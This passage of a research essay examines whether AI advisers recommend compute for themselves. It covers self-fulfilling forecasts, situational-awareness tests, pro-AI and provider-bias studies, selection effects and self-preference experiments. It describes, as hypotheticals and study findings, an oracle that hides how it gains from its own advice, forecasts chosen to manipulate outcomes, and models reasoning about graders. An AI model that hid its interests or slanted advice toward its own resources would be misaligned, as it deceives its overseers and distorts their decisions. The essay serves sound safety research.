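An oracle that knows it is the adviser can also deliberately conceal how it would benefit from its advice. Suppose the laboratory requires its advisers to declare anything they would gain from their own advice. An oracle that doesn't know it is the adviser can neither obey this rule nor deliberately break it. Once it knows, it can declare the benefit, as the operator would want, or leave it out because it expects reviewers to rate the plan lower if they knew. To leave it out, the oracle must also care more about getting the plan accepted than about being candid. Caring too much about the operator's goal could be enough, as Armstrong wrote. But an oracle that wanted the hardware for itself would have a reason to conceal the benefit even when the hardware was no use to the laboratory.

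New chips can help only with later questions, so they are useful to an oracle that wants the best total score over all its answers. The oracle has to know which of next year's answers will count as its own, but this knowledge makes no difference unless it cares about those answers.

However, a goal that covers later questions does not always favour growth. Rubi and Johannes compare an oracle that maximises its total accuracy with one that minimises its total error. The first would want a rapid stream of questions, preferably easy ones, and might well ask for more compute to answer them. The second would prefer no questions, so it might advise the laboratory to stop consulting it.

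Armstrong and O'Rourke considered it crucial to reward one of their oracle designs only for its next answer. Rubi and Johannes call this restriction myopia and think it probably necessary for safety, but they describe an oracle that could defeat the restriction's purpose by treating its own choice as evidence about what similar systems choose. It might accept a worse score today because the same choice, made by its past and future copies, would leave them all better off. It would not need to know which copy it was, because the description "systems that reason like this one" would be enough.

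### Self-fulfilling predictions

An oracle may seem to need the thought "this is my answer" in order to word an answer for its effect. Self-fulfilling forecasts are a good test of this, because an oracle whose only goal is accuracy can still gain from the forecast's effects.

Suppose the director asks whether the laboratory will buy compute for its adviser this year, and she treats the forecast as a sign of what a sensible laboratory would do. She buys the compute 95% of the time if the oracle answers yes, and goes without it 90% of the time if the oracle answers no. An oracle designed only to be accurate should answer yes. That answer would steer the laboratory into upgrading the adviser, even though the oracle's objective gives no weight to getting the chips or to whether they are a good investment.

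Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, worked out an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast before they decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes a probability p, the actual probability becomes:

chance of a run = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

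The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts is correct once the newspaper publishes it. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as the standard of honesty because a forecaster who publishes one still believes it afterwards.

Suppose the newspaper scores its AI with a standard formula, 1 − 2 × (outcome − p)², where the outcome is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. This scoring rule is proper, meaning that when a forecast can't affect events, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what it believes. With the bank, however, the expected scores are as follows.

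| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.89 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a bank run is certain. The announcement is false, but no other forecast would make a run more likely. This forecast scores best because near-certain events are easier to forecast well, and here the forecast can make a run nearly certain.

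Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest. For questions with two answers, they found proper rules that bring it arbitrarily close to honest, but these rules make accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others. For questions with three or more answers, no proper rule can do this. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. In his model, the user can audit the expert, and a simple class of rules removes the incentive to manipulate.

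None of this mathematics refers to the oracle itself. The formula for the bank depends on the published forecast and would be the same whoever published it. A program could try every value of p and print the one with the best expected score. So an oracle can choose a forecast because of its effects if it has a model of "the published forecast" and a built-in connection between that forecast and the one it prints.

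Rubi and Johannes describe an oracle that lacks even this connection. Like Byrnes's self-unaware oracle, it can model the machine it runs on without identifying itself as that machine. If asked about the bank, it would have to predict what the newspaper's AI will publish, which depends on what that AI predicts the newspaper's AI will publish, and so on. A sophisticated enough oracle could find a number that is consistent at every level, such as 10% or 90%. It would then publish a self-fulfilling forecast without treating its answer as a cause of anything.

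Oesterheld and colleagues study procedures in which the forecaster takes the current chance of a bank run as given, reports it, and repeats the process after readers react. Such a forecaster would not pick a number for its own benefit. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% climbs to 90%. The starting point decides whether the bank is likely to survive, though nobody has aimed at either result. Rubi and Johannes think this could be safer than an oracle that chooses among fixed points for a purpose, though still worrying, because no one knows in advance where the forecast will end up.

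Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to remove the effect of the forecast altogether with a "counterfactual oracle". On rare occasions, a device hides the oracle's answer from everyone and rewards the oracle for accuracy once the outcome is known. The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it learns to predict what would happen if nobody did. In their experiment, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the trained oracle forecasts 6, and the company then makes 7.8. For its published forecast to come true, the oracle would have to forecast 10.5.

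The error of 1.8 comes from keeping the oracle indifferent to its influence. The design can also fail when there are several oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but accounts for the effect of the other's, because people will read that one. The two forecasts can stabilise only at a fixed point, so together they may produce a self-fulfilling prophecy even though neither oracle was optimising for one.

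Ordinary training may not determine which kind of oracle developers get. If they train it on historical data, its forecasts never affected the events in the data, so an oracle that reports its beliefs and one that maximises its score look the same until their forecasts can influence events. Suppose forecasts of 80% and 30% would each be accurate if published. The formula above gives the first an expected score of 0.68 and the second 0.58, so a score-maximiser publishes 80%, while a truthful reporter has no preference. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect truthful reporting, because maximising a score takes further calculation that doesn't improve the score during training. That is a reasonable guess for training on historical data, but it is less reassuring for an oracle that developers keep adjusting according to how well its published forecasts turn out, since the adjustments could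 favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

### From "the advising system" to "I"

To recognise itself as the adviser, an oracle has to connect the role in the file with the question it is answering. The software around modern chat models gives them some help by labelling each message as coming from the user, the assistant (the model's own part), or the system (the operator's standing instructions).

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do with these labels. The researchers placed the same short text in an assistant, user or system message, so that only its apparent source changed, and gave all three versions to 25 open-weight models. In 13 models, the internal representation of the assistant version was clearly distinct from the other two. When asked who had written the message, seven models identified the assistant's messages as their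 own, and all seven were among those 13. If the two results were unrelated, the probability of this overlap would be about four in a thousand. One of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 77% for the assistant's messages and at most 7% for the others.

Li and colleagues also edited the internal mark directly in six of the seven models. When they replaced it with the corresponding values from a user message, the models almost entirely stopped claiming the message as their own. The reverse edit made models claim the user's messages more often, though in some cases only slightly. Answers that didn't depend on the source changed little. Under every edit, the models still answered at least 93% correctly when asked to multiply two numbers or repeat the last number in the message. This fits the view that a system can work on a problem without marking anything as its own, although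 these questions are far simpler than planning a drug project.

Another of their tests, a number-guessing game, closely resembles the oracle's situation. One player sets a secret number and the other guesses it. A message states that whoever wrote it is the setter, so the model can take its turn correctly only by working out whether it wrote the message. Several models managed this, and editing the mark changed which role they played, always in the predicted direction when it had an effect. Two other models could identify who had written a message when asked but failed to use this in the game.

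The "self" in these experiments is a role. The researchers wrote the texts, and a model treated them as its own because they appeared in the assistant's position. The description "the assistant in this conversation" works much like Millikan's active self-name because it is connected to what the system does next. The step from that description to "I" is short, but the step from "the advising system" is longer because the model must also learn that the assistant in this conversation is the laboratory's adviser.

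Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to produce a different kind of self-recognition. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read their own and each other's answers to the same questions, and measured how uncertain each model was about the next word. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. A version of one model without post-training showed no such difference. G. and Lindsey explain that before post-training, a model is not exposed to the consequences of its outputs, so it has no incentive to recognise them. This gives some support to Byrnes's hopes for self-supervised learning, but the language models people consult have almost always gone through post-training. The effect was nearly absent in the smallest models and grew with size, and all the models tested were well behind the frontier.

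A model can name itself correctly and still fail to identify text it wrote. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models "Who are you?", and nine always named the right model family. The tenth, GLM-4.5, claimed to be Claude half the time. But when the team showed the models a text and asked which of the ten had written it, the models were right only 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. Almost all their answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. Some models seemed to reason that good writing must come from a famous system.

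A model's description of itself may also be wrong or uninformative. *STEMMA* (2026) used prompts designed to confuse models about their identity, and the models that gave the wrong maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) covers twelve models from six laboratories and concludes that models' descriptions of themselves are generic. A model could therefore correctly infer that it is the adviser and then apply another system's test results to itself. In the worked example, an oracle that wrongly identified itself as K would cut the purchase from 3 million to 1 million without good reason.

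### How much current models know about their situation

The most widely used test of situational awareness is the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 12,000 questions in seven categories. Some ask a model to predict its own behaviour or to tell a test from real use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a typical instruction, which tells the model to respond in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. To follow it, a model has to apply a fact about AI systems to itself, much as an adviser would have to apply a fact about the advising system to itself.

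TakeoverBench's *Situational Awareness* tracks scores on a smaller version of the test. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 59%, and o1-preview, released four months later, scored 75%. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 85%. DeepSeek R1 scored only 56% in early 2025, so the rise was not uniform. The list includes no models from 2026, so it probably understates what the best current systems can do.

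More recently, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in its 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 that the model tended to reason about how graders would judge its outputs, with apparently modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic also found significant rates of such reasoning in Claude Mythos 5, which did not always put it into words. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being under evaluation significantly more often than earlier models had. Reasoning about graders matters more here than a model's knowledge of who made it, because it treats the answer as something that will affect a reader. It doesn't show that the model has any goal beyond a good grade, or that it looks past the present task.

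Whether these tests measure self-knowledge is disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence conflicted. A model might recognise a public test because it has memorised the test, and might describe its own behaviour by repeating a learned pattern. The review gives considerable weight to a 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues, in which models failed well-designed situational awareness tasks. It judges situational awareness in current systems "weakly implausible". That judgement seems too sceptical about simple facts, since many models reliably use the fact that they are an AI or the assistant in a conversation. It is more reasonable for the strategic levels in *The Reasoning Trap*, which would require a system to connect its answer with its own future.

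### When the oracle already knows

In many real deployments, the oracle would know that it is the adviser, unlike the oracle in the worked example. The operator's standing instructions might begin "You are the laboratory's research adviser", and a model that follows the German instruction would have little trouble recognising that this refers to itself. A system might still miss the connection when a file refers to it by an unfamiliar product name, or when its messages are scattered among thousands of documents. G. and Lindsey say they don't know how self-recognition works in such mixed material. But an operator shouldn't count on a capable model not knowing what it is.

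The recommendation does not depend on self-knowledge, and this still matters for judging the advice. Suppose an oracle knows it is the adviser and recommends $3 million of compute for itself. It appears to be acting out of self-interest, but an oracle that didn't know it was the adviser would recommend the same purchase from the same figures. The operator would learn more from how the oracle judges a rival, as in the worked example, than from a situational awareness test, which measures what the system knows and not how it uses that knowledge.

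Keeping the oracle unaware that it is the adviser might prevent some loyalty and concealment, but the laboratory would still receive recommendations to enlarge it, and the oracle could not declare its interest. Controlling what developers reward, as in the consequence-invariant training that Bengio and colleagues propose, remains useful even when the oracle knows which system it is. The laboratory could then tell the oracle that it is the adviser and ask what it would gain from its recommendations.

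## Advice that favours AI without any plan behind it

A language model could recommend buying compute for the advising system without any planning, even though the advice looks planned. Its training data includes a great many articles urging businesses to spend more on AI, so when a laboratory asks how to spend $11 million, the model readily recommends investing in AI, perhaps without comparing the upgrade with anything else. Selection could have the same result. If laboratories keep the advisers that recommend more hardware and drop the rest, the advisers still in use will be ones that recommend it, however they produce that advice.

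Neither of these is instrumental reasoning. The oracle in the worked example would have recommended no compute if the returns had been low enough, but a model that only repeated what it had read about AI would probably recommend compute anyway. An operator can therefore test for planning by changing the figures in the file, and for a learned association by keeping the figures and changing labels, such as by swapping the names of the advising system and the screening robots.

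### How often models recommend AI

Some recent experiments have used labels in this way. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) put the same questions to 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They first asked for advice about investments, subjects to study, careers and startups, using five questions on each topic and five wordings of each question, for a total of 100 prompts. A typical prompt was "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?"

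AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and when it did, its average position was 1.23, so the models usually put it first. It was in nearly every list of subjects and startups, in 61% of the career lists and in 41% of the investment lists. The model that recommended AI least often included it in 57% of its lists.

Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such lists. AI may have been one of the five best sectors to invest in. The wording of the prompts probably also had an effect. Every prompt asked for the best or most promising current options, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite concurrent work which found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

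The test for bias used pay questions with known answers, taken from records that US employers file when they sponsor foreign workers. It compared 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs that had the same year, occupation code, state, industry and wage level. The models overestimated the pay of the AI jobs by 11.0% on average and the pay of the others by 3.5%, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. All 11 models erred in this direction.

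The researchers then changed only the job title. They paired an AI job with a non-AI job 495 times, combined each title with both jobs' details, and asked the models to estimate the salary for each combination. The AI title raised the estimate by about 10%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more according to the records. This is good evidence that the models respond to the title itself. It is less clear that they respond to the word "AI", because the researchers had to swap whole titles, and other words in a title may also suggest higher pay.

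The size of the bias is also uncertain. The records give the prevailing wage, which is an official standard for an occupation in an area, and an employer may pay more. Matching jobs on occupation, state and wage level makes this standard similar for AI and non-AI jobs almost automatically. If employers pay AI staff further above the standard than they pay other staff, some of what looks like exaggeration may be accurate.

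The last experiment by Trabelsi and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses counts of degrees and other credentials. The models estimated how many credentials a programme had awarded in a year, given details such as its title, its region, the size of its institution and the previous year's number. The experiment compared 304 yearly records from AI programmes with 304 from neighbouring fields such as computer science and cybersecurity. The models' estimates were 28% more inflated for the AI programmes. Comparing AI with its closest neighbours should rule out general enthusiasm for technology as the explanation. The difference was larger against computer science alone, though that comparison used only 84 records. Among programmes with a record for the previous year, the 28% difference fell to about 15%, so the exaggeration seems to be smaller when a model has a recent figure to work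 from.

If these habits carried over to the drug project, they would benefit AI in general. More students would take AI courses, more investors would buy shares in AI companies, and some of the money might reach the company that made the model. In the terms used for the analyst's report, such advice refers to its author only by kind. A student who chooses a degree in AI does not give the model that advised her any chips or permissions, and a founder who starts an AI company may compete with the model's maker.

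The instructions in the advice experiment told the models how to format a list but not that they were AI systems. Most would have known this from training anyway, so the experiment can't show whether the knowledge affected their advice. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest it could have contributed, since developers usually tell models that they are AI assistants. They also suggest simpler causes. Writers constantly associate AI with growth, and people who rate a model's answers during training may prefer ambitious ones.

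Training models on text that earlier models wrote could also entrench an existing enthusiasm for AI, but this is not inevitable. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) describes experiments in which models were repeatedly trained on generated text. Their political bias grew, shrank or reversed depending on the leanings of the human writing used at the start.

### Code that favours the model's maker

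A model can also favour one company's products. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) describe how one of them asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to debug a speech-recognition program that used a free service called Dragonfly. Gemini rewrote the code to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly.

The team then tested seven models on about 17,000 programming requests across 30 scenarios. The models mostly chose services from Google and Amazon. Gemini preferred Google in eight of 15 scenarios where Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offered a suitable service. But Meta's Llama also preferred Google to Amazon, so a preference for Google does not show that a model is favouring its maker. The two OpenAI models also did not favour Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud partner.

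When the team supplied code that already used a particular service, the models replaced the service in 2% of cases. Asking for a fair and objective answer did not help. On a smaller set of requests, which the team chose partly because they triggered such changes, the models replaced the service about 30% of the time. Explicitly telling them to keep it cut this to about 10%. Operators worried about favouritism should therefore name the choices the model must leave alone, since a general request for fairness may not help.

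Popularity alone does not seem to explain these preferences, although a widely used service appears in more of the code that models learn from. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' choices with a report on the cloud market, in which Amazon had 32% and Microsoft 23%. The models used Amazon in over 30% of their code for cloud hosting but Microsoft in only 2%. Google may have trained Gemini, deliberately or not, on good examples of code that uses Google's services, but the team had no access to the training data and left the question open.

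Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, designed a better test of whether models favour their own makers. They wrote 20 scenarios in which a program needs an outside service, such as translation or file storage, and several companies offer a comparable one. They tested ten models linked to Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba, and three models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, whose makers have no link to the services in the test. For each linked model, they calculated:

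provider bias = (how often the model chooses its own side's service) − (how often the three unlinked models choose that service)

For example, if a Google model chooses Google's translation service in 60% of its programs and the unlinked models do so in 45%, the bias is 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes much of the effect of popularity, since the unlinked models should also choose a widely discussed service more often. It can't remove all of that effect, because the three unlinked models may have been trained on different data.

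Six of the ten linked models showed a statistically significant bias when they wrote code in a single answer. The bias was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 18.8 points, followed by Amazon's Nova Pro at 12.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini at 7.9. In a task about passing messages between programs, every model used Google's service except Amazon's models, which used Amazon's.

The team also ran ten of the models as agents, each using tools to build a ten-file project over several steps. All seven linked models among them favoured their own side, and six showed significantly more bias than in single answers. The bias reached 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Showing a model the alternatives did not reliably reduce the bias. It cut Nova Pro's bias as an agent from 51.0 points to 10.6, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6.

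An early choice of provider often carried over into files that did different jobs. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file in 76% of its projects, and in those projects Google's average share of the later, unrelated files was 90%. Some of this may be sensible, since a programmer who already has an account with one company saves trouble by using it again. It may also reflect a preference for Google that would have shown up in the later files anyway. A general preference seems less likely to explain the results for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which chose Alibaba first in fewer than 5% of projects. When it did, Alibaba's share of the later files was 78%.

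When an oracle directs a project through repeated consultation, this persistence could matter more than the original bias. If a laboratory follows a slightly biased first recommendation, later recommendations may build on it, each reasonable given what the laboratory has already bought.

### Who gains from the code, and what the models knew

In these studies, the models' advice benefits companies. When Gemini chooses Google's storage service, Google earns more, but the model gets no extra hardware or freedom. The services favoured by OpenAI's models mostly belonged to Microsoft, so OpenAI gained only through a partner.

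One of the 20 scenarios comes closer to an oracle recommending itself. In it, the user requests code that uses a hosted language model, and the options include Gemini, GPT, Nova, Qwen and Granite. A Gemini model that chose Gemini would send more work to its own family, and possibly to another copy of itself. But a user's program that calls a model is very different from a plan to upgrade the particular system that wrote the program. The headline figures also average over all the scenarios, most of which involve ordinary services such as databases and encryption.

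A model could have recognised its maker's services, since most chat models can name the company that made them, but it could favour those services without recognising them. If a company trains its model on a lot of code that uses the company's own services, the model will tend to write similar code even if it cannot identify its maker. Catal and colleagues say their results are not evidence of intent or of any particular mechanism inside the models, and they leave the causes to later research.

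Gemini 2.5 Pro can presumably identify its maker at least as well as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash can, yet in single answers it chose Google less often than the unlinked models did. So being able to identify its maker does not seem to be enough to produce the bias in a model. To find out whether it contributes, researchers would have to change the identity a model attributes to itself without changing its training, as some have done in experiments on how models judge their own work.

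A learned association can also distort the figures used by a system that does plan. Suppose the oracle in the worked example overestimates the returns to compute by 28%, the same error that the models made about AI programmes. It would assume an exponent of 0.64 instead of 0.5 and recommend spending about $3.7 million on compute instead of $3 million. This would lower the laboratory's 47% chance of success by less than half a percentage point, because plans close to the best one are nearly as good. The harm could be much greater if the oracle favoured AI without doing the calculation at all.

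### Evolution and the survival of projects

The other way to get advice that favours AI without planning is selection. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes argued that an oracle without a concept of itself would not try to preserve itself or gather resources. Readers raised the possibility of selection in the discussion below it. One replied that evolution has no concept of itself either, yet it has filled the world with things that evolve and has become more efficient over time, and thought much the same was true of financial markets.

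The argument from selection differs from the instrumental convergence thesis, though people often make both. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and advanced AI, treats them as separate families of arguments. Instrumental convergence requires systems that can plan, whereas selection can favour systems that gain resources even if none of them can plan.

Another reader applied the idea to oracles. If some of many prediction projects happen to give answers that make people more likely to keep them running, the others will shut down at higher rates, and a growing share of the older projects will have this tendency. New projects may then inherit it by copying the older ones.

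A small difference in survival can have a large effect over time. Suppose 100 laboratories each use an advising system, and half the systems habitually recommend more compute for the adviser. A laboratory that has just bought expensive chips is reluctant to waste them, so each year 90% of the systems with the habit stay in use, compared with 80% of the others. After ten years, about 17 systems with the habit remain and about 5 without it. The share with the habit has risen from 50% to 76%, although no system has changed its advice or predicted what the advice would do.

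Here the answering systems benefit from their own advice, unlike the models in the studies of bias. The benefit helps explain why the advice is common, even though no system gave it in order to benefit. But the process works only if systems differ in their advice, the advice affects which of them survive, and the survivors keep the habit or pass it on. The habit would have little chance to spread in a laboratory that replaced its adviser every year with whichever model did best on an independent test.

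The reader who described the projects suggested a similar remedy, making survival depend on accuracy, but noted that a method that predicted accurately in the past may stop working when circumstances change. A system with more hardware may also be more accurate, in which case selection for accuracy would still favour systems that had recommended more hardware and received it.

### Byrnes's levels of optimisation

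Byrnes replied by separating three cases. A rock does things with good consequences no more often than chance. Bacteria at first do so only by chance, but whatever works becomes more common in later generations. He called this Level-1 optimisation. A person can choose an action for its consequences before trying it. He called this Level-2 optimisation.

He at first classed the self-unaware oracle with the rock, since it might preserve itself by accident but would not learn to. Later in the discussion he accepted that any program running on a real machine is open to Level-1 optimisation, whether or not it has a model of the world. He was not very worried about this. He pointed out that engineers are also selecting when they copy the features they like from one camera to the next, and nobody finds that alarming. The reader answered that cameras don't learn, and that evolution is a simple, well-understood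 process that nevertheless produced us.

Byrnes thought that disasters would require Level-2 optimisation. He argued that an AI would need a long series of unusual steps to seize a power grid and avoid being switched off, and that it would be astronomically unlikely to take them all by chance. His opponent tried to construct a counterexample, in which a program whose only goal is to fill computer memory with zeros finds by chance a security flaw that lets it write to more memory. It then finds that certain network requests bring back more zeros, and through further accidents it disables the internet and finally floods the world with deadly radiation. The opponent admitted that this story needed a lot of luck.

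Byrnes has the stronger argument about the disaster. Selection works by small steps that each bring some advantage, and people would have many chances to notice a program that was breaking their networks. But asking for more hardware is a single step, and a laboratory may well reward it. His opponent also recalled a program that won a competition by claiming so much memory that its rivals on the same machine could not run, even though it had no information about them. Selection could easily favour such tricks.

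Byrnes also held that a system needs self-awareness for Level-2 optimisation in the real world. That may be true of how a system chooses its outputs, but the oracle in the worked example showed that it isn't true of the plans a system describes. A recommendation that favours AI may therefore come from neither selection nor a system that knows itself, so checking for those two causes is not enough.

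### Hidden incentives

A year after Byrnes's post, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) produced selection of this kind in a small experiment. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* studies learning systems that can do better by changing the problems they will face later. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its readers like or by making their tastes more predictable. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a system would not learn to act on it however long it trained, and revealed if it would.

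One of their tests was a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. The learner's score in each round is as follows:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives half a point more in the present round, but cooperating adds a whole point to the next one. The researchers trained the learner to care only about the present round, so it should defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

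They then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and a program regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners now often cooperated, especially in large populations. Each learner was still rewarded for the same things, but the copying took place over a longer period and kept learners whose earlier moves had led to high rewards.

Cooperation appeared even when the program compared the learners after every round. A learner that always cooperates scores 0 each round, because it also cooperated in the previous round, while one that always defects scores −0.5. The program therefore copies the cooperators, although any of them could have scored more in that round by defecting. One learning method failed similarly without any copying, and kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

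Each learner in the copying experiments was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. One number can't represent both the learner and a plan for its future, or even either one alone. Yet the learners came to give up immediate points for points they would receive later.

Developers reward a myopic oracle only for its next answer. Suppose one gives a slightly worse answer today because it spends part of the answer arguing for better hardware. If the developers keep whichever versions do best over the following year, they may select for this habit even though it doesn't improve any version's next answer. The consequence-invariant training that Bengio and colleagues propose would avoid this.

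Krueger and colleagues tried a different remedy, called context swapping. They moved each learner to a new copy of the game after every round, so that the benefit of cooperating went to another learner. This nearly eliminated cooperation in most cases, though with ten learners and a comparison after every round, it still occurred up to 20% of the time. For advising systems, the equivalent would be to give new hardware to a different version of the system than the one that recommended it.

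The remedy did not work in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed the simulated readers' interests faster and further. The training had this effect only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that a system has to be fairly good at its job before this kind of selection reveals the incentive. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would change people, it can't show how strongly real recommenders do this.

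Others have since studied related effects in language models. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) takes earlier research on how people adapt to recommenders and applies it to conversations with language models. It cites evidence that users' early exchanges with a model shape how they use it later. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes misaligned behaviour that arises when models compete for audiences. Advisers that compete for a laboratory's business and influence what it asks next would be under similar pressures, though neither paper concerns advice about hardware.

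An operator may not be able to detect selection by changing the figures in a question. That test would expose a system that recommends compute regardless of the returns. But if laboratories are more likely to accept advice that the figures support, selection might also favour systems that recommend compute only in those cases. To find out whether selection has affected the system, the operator would need to know which earlier versions the developers discarded and why.

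## Experiments on whether models favour themselves only when they know who they are

To test whether self-knowledge makes a model favour itself, researchers have to change which system the model identifies as and keep everything else the same. With some language models, a one-line instruction is enough to do this. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) used this method in many of its 72 experiments, which took about 41,000 queries to eight models. The experiments measured self-preference, a model's tendency to rate itself, its work or things linked to it above comparable alternatives.

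### Pleasant words and assigned names

The basic test was a word game. The model received eight pleasant words, such as "love" and "peace", and eight unpleasant ones, such as "war" and "failure", and had to write one of two names after each, for example GPT or Gemini. Its score was the share of words it assigned in its own favour, by pairing its own name with a pleasant word or its rival's name with an unpleasant one. A model with no preference would score about 0.5.

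On the companies' public websites, every model had a strong preference for its own name. GPT-4o scored 0.90 against Claude and 0.98 against Gemini. The lowest of the six scores was 0.87, for Gemini 2.5 Flash against Claude. The team then repeated the GPT-4o tests with three times as many queries through the programming interface, which developers use to send questions straight to a model. There the preference was gone, and GPT-4o scored 0.51 against Claude and 0.53 against Gemini.

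The likely reason is that the ChatGPT website adds instructions to each conversation, which reportedly begin by telling the model that it is ChatGPT. The programming interface does not add these instructions, and without them GPT-4o could barely identify itself. When the team asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0.

Lehr and colleagues therefore added the missing line naming the model, and in some runs they used a rival's name instead. The scores below measure the preference for the model's real name.

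| Model and rival | Instructions give its real name | Instructions give the rival's name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini | 0.94 | under 0.01 |
| GPT-4o against Claude | 0.91 | under 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against GPT | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude | 0.90 | 0.12 |

GPT-4o favoured GPT about as much as it had on the website when the instructions gave its real name. When they gave a rival's name instead, it assigned nearly all the pleasant words to that rival. The preference reversed in every case except when Gemini was given GPT's name, and Gemini had barely adopted that false identity. In a version of the game that replaced the pleasant words with words such as "I" and "mine", it linked them to GPT only slightly more often than to Gemini. This fits the view that the preference follows whatever the model identifies with.

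Models from four other families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral) showed the same pattern. GPT-4o and Gemini also showed it when the team told them that they were Kingo, a model that doesn't exist. They could not have learned to favour Kingo from their training data, so the preference must have come from the instruction.

To check whether merely reading a name makes a model favour it, the team tried the instruction "You are not ChatGPT". This often strengthened the preference for the other model. If the name alone mattered, the instruction should have raised the preference for GPT as much as "You are ChatGPT" did.

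The models might also have been role-playing. Lehr and colleagues argue against this because adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased left Gemini's preference unchanged and reduced GPT-4o's only slightly. This is weak evidence, because a request for fairness also failed in the programming study by Zhang and colleagues, which gave the models no role to play. Models may just be bad at following such requests. The distinction hardly matters to an operator, because an oracle playing a self-interested adviser gives the same advice as a self-interested oracle.

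The false names also show that a model's favouritism can benefit a competitor, as when GPT-4o favours Gemini because it takes itself to be Gemini. GPT-4o is then like the analyst who wrongly believed that Department F was hers and asked for too many posts for it.

Some of the models' learned preferences persisted whichever name they were given. GPT-4o's preference between OpenAI and Google switched with its assigned name, but it favoured Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over OpenAI's, Sam Altman, under both names. Its preference for Pichai was weaker when it was given its own name.

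### A job candidate, a security product and a medical chatbot

A model that favours its own name in a word game, where nothing is at stake, might still give impartial advice. Lehr and colleagues therefore wrote three realistic requests for advice. In one, an executive asks about a candidate for a marketing job who praises one language model and dismisses another. In the others, a software firm is considering a security product built on one of the models, and a hospital is considering a medical chatbot built on one. The models gave ratings on a seven-point scale, and the team collected 240 answers for each combination of request and assigned name.

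GPT-4o gave these average ratings when the two models in the request were GPT and Gemini:

| What GPT-4o rated | As "ChatGPT": GPT version | As "ChatGPT": Gemini version | As "Gemini": GPT version | As "Gemini": Gemini version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| job candidate | 5.17 | 4.98 | 5.05 | 5.12 |
| security product | 5.74 | 5.62 | 5.60 | 5.88 |
| medical chatbot (safety) | 4.77 | 4.61 | 4.57 | 5.12 |

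In each row, GPT-4o preferred the version linked to the name in its instructions. Across all the requests, the models significantly favoured that version in 20 of 24 comparisons. GPT-4o did so in all 12 of its comparisons and Gemini 2.0 Flash in eight. Gemini showed no preference in three of the remaining four and favoured the other version in one.

Most of the differences are under a quarter of a point. Lehr and colleagues reply that the models' answers vary little and cover only a small part of the scale, so small differences in the averages can still determine many choices. They estimate that the answers favoured the version linked to the assigned name 65.6% of the time. Telling the models to be neutral lowered this only to 64.9%.

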